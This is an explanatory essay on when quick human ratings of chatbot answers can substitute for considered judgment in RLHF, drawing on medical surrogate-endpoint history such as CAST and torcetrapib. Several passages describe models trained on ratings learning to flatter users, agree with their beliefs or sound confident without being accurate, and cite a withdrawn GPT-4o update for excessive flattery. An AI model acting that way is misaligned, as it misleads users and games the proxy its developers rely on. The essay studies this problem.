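# When quick human ratings can stand in for considered judgment in training AI

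## Quick ratings, considered judgment and surrogate endpoints

A quick rating is a verdict that a person gives on an AI model's response in seconds or at the end of a chat, such as a click on the better of two answers, a score from one to five, or a thumbs-up. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect these ratings in large numbers to train models and decide which version to release. The companies usually want to know people's considered judgment, which is how they would judge a response after more time, after checking it, or after living with the results of its advice. Quick ratings often match considered judgment, but not always. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to a confident answer about a tax deduction and learn months later that it was wrong, when the thumbs-up is already in the training data.

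Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. A drug trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take years, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, as a stand-in. Biostatisticians call the stand-in a surrogate endpoint, and since the late 1980s they have developed tests of when the substitution is safe. Some researchers now apply these ideas to AI. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) treat the score that one language model gives to another's answer as a surrogate for a more expensive judgment. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies the same approach to deciding whether to release a system.

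### How ratings shape a model

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it receives. Developers turn it into an assistant in a further phase called post-training, where they use human ratings mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides RLHF into three steps. In the first, developers train the model on carefully chosen questions and answers until it responds in that form.

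Next they collect ratings. A rater typically sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale without one, though developers often reduce the reply to a plain choice of A or B before training. The preferred answer need not be correct, as Lambert points out; it only has to beat the alternative on the screen. With these choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which assigns a number r to any response. In the standard version, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B:

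P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, the reward model gives each a one-half chance of being preferred. If one leads by a point, its chance is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predicted chances fit the raters' choices.

In the last step, the language model writes several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. No rater needs to read these responses. Training therefore raises a predicted rating, which stands in for a real rating, which in turn stands in for considered judgment. Lambert calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers, a method called direct preference optimization, but the language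 model still learns from the raters' choices.

RLHF is now only one part of post-training. When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics or coding, developers reward correct answers directly. AI models also supply many of the preference labels that people used to give. Human preferences matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or the usefulness of advice. According to Lambert, leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

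Ordinary users also rate responses, and their ratings can affect both training and release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. Before a release, OpenAI also runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new version and the company looks at their thumbs, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. It weighs these results alongside capability tests, safety tests and hands-on trials by staff. OpenAI launched the April update because the users who tried it seemed to like it, although some expert testers had reported that its behavior felt slightly off. Within days, the company withdrew the update for excessive flattery.

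### What a label costs

Quick ratings are appealing largely because they take little human time. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of training AI on such ratings, contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per pair. Each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. Chat responses take longer to read. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged just under a minute per judgment. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) needed 419 seconds, about seven minutes, just to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult question.

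Careful expert assessment costs far more. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, people from the relevant occupation compared finished products such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks. An expert grading a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which comes to $86 at median wages and probably more at the rates such experts can charge. At that pace, 100,000 labels would take roughly 180,000 hours and $8.6 million in wages alone, compared with 1,600 hours for quick ratings at 57 seconds each. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human preference label at about $1, or above $10 in some cases, and that of a label from an AI model at less than one cent.

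Part of this gap comes from the material, since a slide deck takes longer to inspect than a chat reply. *PERSONAJUDGE* compares timings on the same items. When evaluators went back over them and explained their reasons aloud, the total time rose from about one minute per item to about six. This is an imperfect measure of how long considered judgment takes, because the evaluators were explaining choices they had already made and had no new information with which to revise them.

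Delay matters as well as money. Lambert reports that preference data work best when the responses come from a recent version of the model in training, so labels that arrive late may apply to a version the developers have already replaced. Spending more also can't remove the wait to learn how a piece of advice turned out.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

An endpoint is a result that researchers use to compare treatments in a clinical trial. The true endpoint is the outcome that matters, which for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is whether people feel better, function better or live longer. A surrogate endpoint is a quicker or cheaper measure that researchers use in its place. Surrogates are common in medicine. Between 2010 and 2012, the FDA based 45 percent of its new drug approvals on a surrogate endpoint.

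Blood pressure is a familiar surrogate for stroke. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, explained that lowering a patient's blood pressure brings no immediate benefit in itself and doesn't improve physical functioning. But trials had amply shown that it reduces the risk of heart attack and stroke, so the makers of a new blood-pressure drug need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure. This takes fewer patients and less time than waiting for enough strokes to occur. A later meta-analysis, cited as an example in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, pooled 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants and found that the reduction in stroke was proportional to the fall in systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading.

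Even reductions in blood pressure track reductions in stroke fairly loosely. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) examined 18 trials that compared blood-pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment. Differences in systolic pressure accounted for 41 percent of the variation in stroke reduction across trials, and differences in diastolic pressure, the lower number, for 64 percent. On their own scale of surrogate quality, they nonetheless gave systolic pressure a B+ and diastolic pressure an A. Anyone who hopes to validate a quick rating might keep those figures in mind, since medical researchers treat blood pressure as the nearest thing they have to a gold standard for surrogates.

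What should a measure have to do to earn the name of surrogate? The statisticians and physicians who discussed this in the 1980s mostly asked for a good correlation with the true endpoint, together with a biological reason to expect one. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, asked for more. The statistical test in a trial starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment makes no difference. Prentice reserved the word "surrogate" for a measure on which a test of that hypothesis is also a valid test of the same hypothesis about the true endpoint. If a trial finds that the drug changes the surrogate, one may conclude that it changes the outcome too, and if the drug has no effect on the surrogate, it has none on the outcome. (Prentice went on to derive formal criteria for checking this in data.)

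The definition concerns comparisons between treatments, so a correlation among patients is not enough to make a measure a surrogate. Patients with a worse reading may die sooner, but a drug that improves the reading may still do nothing for them, or harm them, as some trusted drugs did. Prentice also held that a measure is a surrogate only for particular treatments, and he thought the search for a universal one impractical. Blood pressure may work for comparing two blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol, because those can prevent heart disease without changing blood pressure. In his other example, how much people smoke could stand in for lung cancer in a trial of educational programs, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent the disease.

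### From drug trials to model versions

The terms of a drug trial translate into those of model development as follows.

| In a clinical trial | Blood-pressure example | In model development | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | New drug against placebo | New model version against old | Z |
| Patient | Person at risk of stroke | Prompt or user | |
| Trial | One randomized comparison | One comparison of two versions on the same population of prompts or users | |
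| Surrogate endpoint | Blood pressure | Quick rating | S |
| True endpoint | Stroke | Considered judgment | T |

Z equals 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. When raters give scores, the gain in S is the average score under Z = 1 minus the average under Z = 0. When they choose between two answers, S indicates whether the rater picked the new version's answer, and a win rate of one half means no gain. T takes the same form but comes from a slower protocol, whose details developers must fix in advance. Prentice's idea is that a test of whether S differs between the versions must also be a valid test of whether T differs. His point about cholesterol drugs also applies here. A rating might work well for comparing two versions that differ in clarity but badly for comparing two that differ in how readily they flatter.

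Prompts even have an advantage over patients, because both versions can answer the same prompt, whereas a patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the treatments. The analogy is weaker in three other respects.

Training on ratings changes the model being rated, whereas a drug stays the same throughout its trial. The company may have picked the drug because it lowered blood pressure in earlier tests, which is a mild form of selection on the surrogate. Training on ratings selects much more strongly, because each update moves the model in whatever direction raises the predicted S. If raters favor long answers somewhat more than the content deserves, training will produce longer answers. Lambert names length, formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs among the known biases of preference data, and all of them can pass into the finished model. Training on S may therefore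 weaken a link between S and T that held for earlier versions of the model. There is no comparable reason to expect the link between blood pressure and stroke to weaken when drug trials rely on it.

Considered judgment also differs from a medical outcome such as a stroke because it doesn't exist independently of the people judging. Doctors can disagree about whether a patient has had a minor stroke, and Ellenberg noted that every outcome except death is measured with some uncertainty, but a stroke is an event in the body whatever the doctors conclude. In *GDPval*, experts spent over an hour on the average comparison, yet agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, 23 percent of their ratings favored the model's work.

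Disagreement of this size limits how often any quick rating can match an expert's verdict. Suppose, as a simplification, that there are no ties, each comparison has one right verdict, and every expert independently reaches it with the same probability. Agreement of 71 percent then implies a probability of about 82 percent, so even a rating that was always right would match a single expert's verdict only about 82 percent of the time. Averaging several experts' verdicts raises this limit, but it costs several times as much and doesn't remove a bias that all the experts share.

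Finally, a rating does not cause the considered judgment. High blood pressure contributes to strokes, and a drug that lowers it prevents some of them. Regulators rely on this kind of knowledge. *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), an entry in the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, generally requires a clear mechanism as well as trial data. A thumbs-up has no such mechanism, because the click does not change the response. Landesberg and Narayan describe their cheap score and their expensive verdict as "parallel measurements of the response", and the same holds for S and T. The new version changes the response, which people then judge twice, once quickly and once with care.

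A quick rating can track considered judgment only as far as both depend on the same features of the response. Flattery may raise the quick rating while leaving the considered judgment unchanged or lowering it. A fabricated citation may lower only the considered judgment, because a hurried rater has no time to look it up. Developers can't use physiology to rule out such cases, so they have to collect both verdicts and compare them. They also need to keep the two verdicts separate, because a person who gives both may remember the first while forming the second. The quick rating will then appear to predict the considered judgment better than it would with a fresh judge.

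## How trusted surrogates failed in medicine, and why

Doctors have sometimes trusted bad surrogates even when they understood the physiology. In the best-known failures, they could explain why the measure should predict the outcome, patients with better readings tended to live longer, and the drugs improved the readings. Only large randomized trials that counted deaths and heart attacks showed that the drugs did no good or killed people.

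### Irregular heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have ventricular extra beats, in which the heart's main pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. These beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that is soon fatal without an electric shock. Survivors with extra beats had a higher risk of sudden death, and epidemiologists linked between a quarter and a half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Companies had developed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. Leefmann (2021) recounts in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* that doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent cardiac deaths.

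Even the cardiologist Bernard Lown, who promoted the theory that extra beats bring on sudden death, thought that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress them. Leefmann relays Bennett Holman's account of a conference where the FDA and drug companies discussed whether trials could measure suppression of extra beats instead of deaths. According to Holman, the head of the expert panel had company support and prevented critical discussion when researchers asked for it. The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its members acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit.

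The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. Its investigators recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. They first tried the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient and checked with a portable heart monitor whether the beats subsided. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 responded to one of the drugs. The investigators randomly assigned only these patients to an active drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the desired change in the surrogate.

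After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). Deaths from arrhythmia and nonfatal cardiac arrests together totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped this part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. Statisticians now call it the surrogate paradox when a surrogate improves but the outcome it normally predicts gets worse.

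Nobody has established exactly how the drugs killed. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) describes one proposed mechanism. The drugs slow the electrical signal that spreads through the heart, which can let the signal circle back and trigger the muscle again. If this is right, the drugs suppressed common extra beats while making a rarer, fatal rhythm more likely, and a count of extra beats would have shown only the improvement.

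Other drugs for irregular rhythms also did harm. CAST's investigators found similar results for moricizine in a second part of the trial. In another trial, of d-sotalol, which acts on a different electrical current in the heart, 5.0 percent of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1 percent on placebo. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of lorcainide in which the investigators saw results for both arrhythmias and deaths. Among patients with heart recordings six weeks after a suspected heart attack, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients assigned to lorcainide had died, compared with only 1 of the 47 assigned to placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective drug against arrhythmia and that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. The comparison of arrhythmias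 also left out the patients who had died, because they could have no recording at week six. A company that surveys only the people who still use its chatbot similarly leaves out those who stopped.

### HDL cholesterol

HDL cholesterol is called "good" cholesterol because people with more of it had less heart disease in population studies. LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, contributes to disease in the arteries. A blood protein called CETP moves cholesterol from HDL particles into others, including LDL. The review *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* traces interest in blocking this protein to Japanese families with mutations in the CETP gene, who had very high HDL and low LDL. Rabbits also developed less arterial disease when researchers blocked their CETP. Torcetrapib, the first CETP-blocking drug to reach a large outcome trial, raised HDL by 60 to 100 percent in early studies.

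That trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people aged 45 to 75 who had cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. They first spent four to ten weeks on lifestyle advice and, if needed, atorvastatin, a standard LDL-lowering drug. Then 7,533 were randomly assigned to take torcetrapib with atorvastatin, and 7,534 to take a placebo with atorvastatin. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking torcetrapib. The investigators planned to follow them for about four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days because heart attacks and deaths were more common among patients on torcetrapib.

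*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported that the surrogate had improved greatly after a year on torcetrapib, with HDL up 72.1 percent and LDL down 24.9 percent. Yet 6.2 percent of the patients on torcetrapib had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0 percent of the comparison group. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in two groups, was 1.25 (95 percent confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44). For death from any cause it was 1.58 (1.14 to 2.19). The torcetrapib group had 49 cardiovascular deaths and 40 deaths from other causes, while the comparison group had 35 and 20.

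Torcetrapib had also raised blood pressure and disturbed the body's salt balance. Systolic pressure rose by 5.4 mm Hg, compared with 0.9 in the other group, and short early trials in patients had already found a rise. Potassium fell, while sodium, bicarbonate and aldosterone rose. Aldosterone is an adrenal hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and lose potassium. Later laboratory work showed that torcetrapib makes adrenal cells release more aldosterone, and that the drug's side effects also appear in animals that have no CETP. Pharmacologists call these effects off-target because blocking CETP could not have caused them in those animals.

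These effects are the most likely explanation for the harm, but the evidence from patients is mixed. Additional analyses in the American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) found that 0.9 percent of patients whose blood pressure had risen by more than 2.5 mm Hg died, compared with 1.5 percent of the rest. Larger falls in potassium and larger rises in bicarbonate were associated with more deaths, as one would expect if aldosterone were responsible. The investigators made these comparisons after seeing the results, and the patients may have differed in other ways. Barter and colleagues called the mechanism unknown and did not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Nearly two decades later, Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*,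 treated the harm as specific to torcetrapib, because other drugs that block CETP had not caused it.

Off-target effects might explain the extra deaths, but not why such a large rise in HDL did so little to offset them. *High-Density Lipoprotein* argues that if HDL were as protective as its supporters believed, the side effects would have had to be implausibly severe to cancel the benefit. Trials of three later drugs, which had no comparable side effects, suggest a simpler explanation, that raising HDL gives little protection.

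| Drug | Patients | Rise in HDL | Fall in LDL | Rate of major events relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | 72% | 25% | 1.25 |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | 31–40% | Negligible | 1.04 |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | 95% | 22% | 1.01 |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | 138% | 23% | 0.91 |

The cholesterol figures for evacetrapib and anacetrapib come from earlier, smaller trials. Among the later drugs, only anacetrapib clearly reduced major events. It raised HDL the most, but it also lowered LDL, and its benefit was about what a statin achieves for a similar reduction in harmful cholesterol. Evacetrapib also lowered LDL but showed no visible benefit, perhaps because its trial lasted only 26 months. Dalcetrapib, which left LDL unchanged, did not help patients, and those whose HDL changed most did no better than the others. In genetic studies, people who inherit variants that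 raise HDL alone do not have less heart disease either. On balance, the evidence indicates that HDL was a marker of lower risk and that raising it doesn't itself prevent heart attacks.

### Blood sugar

Doctors judge diabetes drugs largely by HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. They do so because diabetes is a disease of high blood sugar and its complications include damage to the heart and blood vessels. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar and HbA1c in short trials. The FDA approved it on that evidence in 1999, and European regulators did the same in 2000.

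*Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened after rosiglitazone's approval. The RECORD trial followed 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes for about six years to see whether adding the drug to standard treatment affected cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. RECORD and pooled analyses of other trials, published about ten years after approval, showed no reduction in cardiovascular risk. Patients on rosiglitazone went to hospital with heart failure more often, and they may have had more heart attacks. The drug came off the European market in 2010, after regulators reassessed it.

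Rosiglitazone did lower blood sugar, and the FDA still accepts HbA1c, a reproducible measure of blood sugar, as a surrogate in trials of diabetes drugs (Ayupova, Solovyeva et al., *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*, 2025). The error was assuming that lowering blood sugar would make the heart healthier, whatever else the drug did. A surrogate may correlate with one clinical outcome but not with others (DeMets, *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*). Validating a quick rating therefore requires specifying which judgment it stands for. For example, a rating that predicts whether experts find an answer clear may not predict whether they find it safe to follow.

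Similar failures have occurred elsewhere in medicine. Fluoride increased bone density in women with osteoporosis but did not reduce their risk of spinal fractures. In septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure during infection, the drug 546C88 resolved the shock in more patients within 72 hours but raised the death rate, according to Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies*.

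### Why surrogates fail

In a 1996 paper, the statisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets sorted such failures into four patterns and warned that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Each pattern departs from an ideal case in which the disease harms the patient through a single chain of events, the surrogate is a link in that chain, and the drug affects the patient only through that link. Lecture slides from the University of Washington reproduce their diagrams of all five cases.

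A quick rating is never a link in such a chain, so to apply the patterns to AI we have to ask which features of a response raise its rating and whether those features also improve people's considered judgment of it.

A surrogate may reflect a disease, or a person's risk of it, without contributing to the harm. A drug can then improve the surrogate without helping the patient. HDL cholesterol seems to have been such a surrogate. In AI, raters may favor a confident tone because people who know a subject often sound confident. Training a model to sound confident will then raise its ratings without making it more accurate.

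Sometimes the surrogate does lie on a causal path, but the disease also causes harm by other paths that the drug doesn't affect. Epidemiologists had linked at most about half of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms, so even a drug that safely abolished those rhythms might have failed to prevent many of the deaths. In such a case the gain on the surrogate is real, but it overstates the gain in survival. Likewise, a new model version that writes more clearly may win most quick comparisons even if it makes as many factual errors as the old one, and a careful judge would count those errors heavily.

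A drug can also help patients without changing the surrogate. Ellenberg gives the example of interferon gamma, a treatment for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder of the immune system. The drug strongly protected patients against serious bacterial infections but didn't change the laboratory markers through which doctors had expected it to work. Researchers who relied on those markers would have rejected a good drug. A developer who relies on quick ratings could likewise reject a model version that has stopped inventing citations, because raters may not notice the improvement.

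Finally, a drug may have effects unrelated to the disease. Ellenberg describes trials of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, for prostate cancer between 1960 and 1975. High doses shrank tumors and delayed the disease, but men on a low dose or a placebo lived longer, almost certainly because the high doses damaged the heart. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone is another example. Similarly, an update that makes a chatbot's answers more pleasant could also make the chatbot more likely to reveal private information, and raters comparing answers to ordinary questions would have no chance to notice.

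Real cases don't always fit one pattern. Torcetrapib combined a surrogate that was probably off the causal path with harmful side effects. In CAST, the drugs increased deaths from the kind of disorder they seemed to be treating, so the harm was related to the disease. The patterns are most useful as a checklist before relying on a surrogate, and even good evidence that the surrogate is on the causal path may not be enough.

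Genetic studies had long supported the view that lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, causes heart disease. This was stronger evidence than there ever was for HDL. In a trial reported in November 2026, the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78 percent, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But among 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high levels of the particle, the drug did not significantly reduce a combined count of cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks, strokes and urgent heart procedures (Campbell, 2026, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*). The result doesn't prove that lipoprotein(a) is harmless, because inherited differences act over a lifetime, while these patients were already ill when they started treatment.

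### How far surrogates overstate benefits

Even when a surrogate correctly shows that a treatment helps, it can exaggerate how much. Ciani and colleagues cite a 2013 study, also led by Ciani, that compared randomized trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with trials whose main outcome mattered directly to patients, such as survival. After adjusting for differences between the trials, the researchers found that treatment effects, expressed as odds ratios, were typically larger in the surrogate trials by a ratio of 1.46 (95 percent confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04).

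If trials measuring the real outcome find, on average, that treatment multiplies the odds of a good result by 1.2, a ratio of 1.46 implies that trials using a surrogate would report about 1.75. The claim that surrogates overstate benefits by more than 40 percent comes from this ratio. But the confidence interval is wide, ranging from a 5 percent exaggeration to a doubling.

The comparison was also between different trials, which may have tested different treatments for different diseases, and researchers can adjust only for differences they measured. A larger effect on the surrogate is not necessarily an error, because a drug may well change a blood test result more than it changes survival, even when the test is a good guide to which drugs work. The mistake is to treat the size of the effect on the blood test as an estimate of the effect on survival. Similarly, a model version that wins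 60 percent of quick comparisons may also win on considered judgment, but there is no reason to assume it will win by the same margin.

Researchers often leave this correction to readers. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 randomized trials published in 2005 and 2006, of which 107 had a surrogate as their main outcome. Only about a third of those reports discussed whether anyone had validated the surrogate.

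### What the successful surrogates had

Blood pressure had the same kinds of support as the failed surrogates. People with high readings have more strokes, and doctors can explain why. But it also had many randomized trials that recorded both blood pressure and strokes. In 1993 Ellenberg could already cite a pooled analysis of randomized drug trials and two large trials in older patients. The meta-analysis of 123 trials came later.

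These trials covered several classes of blood-pressure drug, each with its own side effects. Some make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, others slow the heart, and others relax the blood vessels. If only one class had prevented strokes, the benefit might have come from some other property of those drugs. When drugs that work in different ways prevent strokes roughly in proportion to how far they lower blood pressure, the lower pressure is the most likely explanation, and a new drug that lowers it has a good chance of preventing strokes too.

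HIV research shows why it matters to test surrogates in trials of treatments. The older of the two candidate surrogates was the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Ellenberg called it a well-documented predictor of how patients would fare. But in a large placebo-controlled trial, the drug zidovudine changed the CD4 count of infected people without symptoms and did not slow their disease or reduce deaths. The count was far better at predicting which patients would become ill than whether a treatment would help them.

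Viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood, has been a more reliable surrogate. Ayupova and colleagues describe a reduction in viral load as a reliable predictor of slower disease progression and a lower risk of AIDS. They cite it as a surrogate whose predictive value is supported by pooled analyses and clinical trials as well as population studies. Viral load is also closer to the cause of the illness. Drugs that block the virus at different stages of its reproduction all reduce viral load, so measuring it can capture the main benefit of several classes of treatment.

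None of the three failed surrogates had comparable evidence when doctors began to rely on it. The case for suppressing extra heartbeats rested on physiology, studies of patients' risk and trials that measured only the beats. Population studies and animal experiments supported HDL, but no large trial had shown that raising it prevented heart attacks. For rosiglitazone, the evidence came from short trials that measured blood sugar. In each case, researchers knew that patients with better readings did better and that the drug improved the readings, and they inferred that the drug would help patients. For a quick rating, the equivalent of the missing evidence would be a set of past comparisons between model versions that had been changed in different ways, with both quick ratings and considered judgments for each comparison.

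Even this kind of evidence can't rule out a new side effect. LDL cholesterol is also a well-supported surrogate, because statins and other classes of drug reduce cardiovascular risk by roughly 22 percent for each millimole per liter they take off LDL. In ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 0.58 millimoles per liter relative to the comparison group. At that rate, the LDL reduction alone should have cut major events by about 13 percent, given enough time, but they rose by 25 percent.

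## Defining the considered judgment that the ratings stand for

The investigators in the heart-drug trials knew which outcome mattered and could count it. A developer validating a quick rating first has to decide what considered judgment means, because different ways of carefully judging a response can lead to different verdicts. For example, someone who asked about a tax deduction may still like the answer after rereading it, while an accountant who checks it finds that it relies on a rule that no longer exists.

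The definition of considered judgment needs to be a protocol that someone could carry out. It should state who judges, what they may look up, how long they have, what question they answer, and how the developer will combine verdicts that differ. A phrase such as "what users would want on reflection" specifies none of this. Developers should settle these details before they collect any verdicts, or they may choose the definition that their quick rating predicts best.

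### Ways of collecting a considered judgment

The simplest way to collect considered judgments is to give ordinary raters more time. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) tested whether time to think improves people's judgment of political news. Participants saw 16 headlines from social media, half of them false, and said whether each accurately described a real event. They first had to answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which left them little capacity to reflect. Then they saw the headline again and answered with no time limit and nothing to remember.

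After reflecting, participants believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The odds of accepting a true headline, relative to the odds of accepting a false one, rose by roughly 40 percent. Participants favored headlines that suited their politics by about the same margin before and after reflection, although some psychologists had predicted that thinking would make people more partisan because they would use it to defend what they already believed. These results are good evidence that deliberation helps when a question has a correct answer, but weaker evidence that it helps with questions such as whether advice is tactful, where researchers have no correct answers to score against.

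The experiment also supports taking the slow verdict from someone who hasn't already given a quick one. A separate group answered only once, with no time limit. On headlines that went against their politics, these people told true from false better than those who had first answered in a hurry. The hurried group's final answers apparently stayed too close to their initial ones.

Researchers can also help raters reflect. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, asked 30 crowd workers to judge the fairness of short texts and explain which parts of their background had influenced their judgments. The session had only two rounds of judging and took 32 minutes on average. Some workers slowed down, considered other people's perspectives and changed their minds, though the exercise could also feel emotionally exposing. The study had no comparison group and no independent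 standard of fairness, so it can't show that the revised judgments were better.

More time doesn't help a rater who lacks the knowledge to spot an error. When a response makes factual claims, developers can ask an expert to check them against the sources. Experts are expensive, as *GDPval* showed, and they may overlook what users need. An accountant can confirm that a tax answer is correct without noticing that most people couldn't follow it.

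Users learn more about a response when they act on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends and again after a related event. Two participants ran into problems that were not obvious from reading the response. One confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. The other cooked from a generated recipe and needed YouTube to make sense of the instructions.

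Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, of which 71 received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. The change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but the researchers tested five qualities, and the result would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. The conversations that received a second rating may also have been unusual.

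The study shows that hindsight is hard to define. The extension requested the second rating when it found an email on the same topic that shared enough words with the conversation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that such an email doesn't prove the user acted on the advice. Most of the conversations concerned homework, for which a grade might arrive weeks later. A usable protocol would have to specify how long to wait and how to confirm that the user followed the response. Hindsight judgments also depend on luck as well as quality, since sensible advice can turn out badly.

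Discussion can also correct mistakes. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used it to build a test of whether AI models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring a batch of 15 proposals alone, discussed disagreements with a partner for 60 minutes, and then revised the scores.

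Baig and colleagues used transcripts of the discussions to trace the causes of disagreements. Talking might resolve the 17 percent that came from one researcher misreading the proposal and the 9 percent that came from one not knowing about earlier work. But an hour of conversation may not settle the 23 percent that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, or the 21 percent that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility.

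To test whether discussion had helped, they compared each researcher's preferences with those of two others who had discussed the same proposals separately, since partners may agree simply because they have talked to each other. Agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 49 percent afterwards, both close to chance. It was clearly higher only when researchers reported strong confidence after discussion, at 68 percent across 65 comparisons, compared with 59 percent for strongly confident verdicts before discussion. These samples are small, so they provide only weak evidence that discussion itself helped.

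### Rawls's considered judgments

The term "considered judgment" comes from moral philosophy, where John Rawls used it for judgments that people make in favorable conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person should be reasonably well informed, should not be frightened or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the verdict. Quick raters often don't meet these conditions. A contractor with seconds per item can't become well informed, and a user has a personal stake in the verdict when the chatbot has just praised them.

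For Rawls, considered judgments were only a starting point. One compares them with general principles and revises whichever seems less defensible until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. Suppose a rater prefers the more reassuring of two answers to a worried patient, but also believes that medical advice should never hide a serious risk. If the reassuring answer hides such a risk, the rater has to change either the preference or the principle. In the full version, one considers every principle that might plausibly fit and all the relevant arguments.

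Rawls doubted that anyone could reach reflective equilibrium. A trial therefore can't use the verdicts of an idealized judge who had reached it as the true endpoint, because nobody can collect them. The ideal can still help us criticize protocols that people can carry out. It gives a reason to prefer judges who know the relevant facts and have no stake in the result, and to let them revise a scoring guide when it conflicts with their verdicts on particular cases.

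Rawls also proposed discarding judgments that people make with hesitation, much as Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident verdicts for their final test. Critics reply that lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment in advance, and that excluding such judgments may introduce its own distortion. Developers who keep only confident verdicts will validate the quick rating only on clear cases, so they will learn nothing about how it performs on doubtful ones.

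### Preferences that people construct when asked

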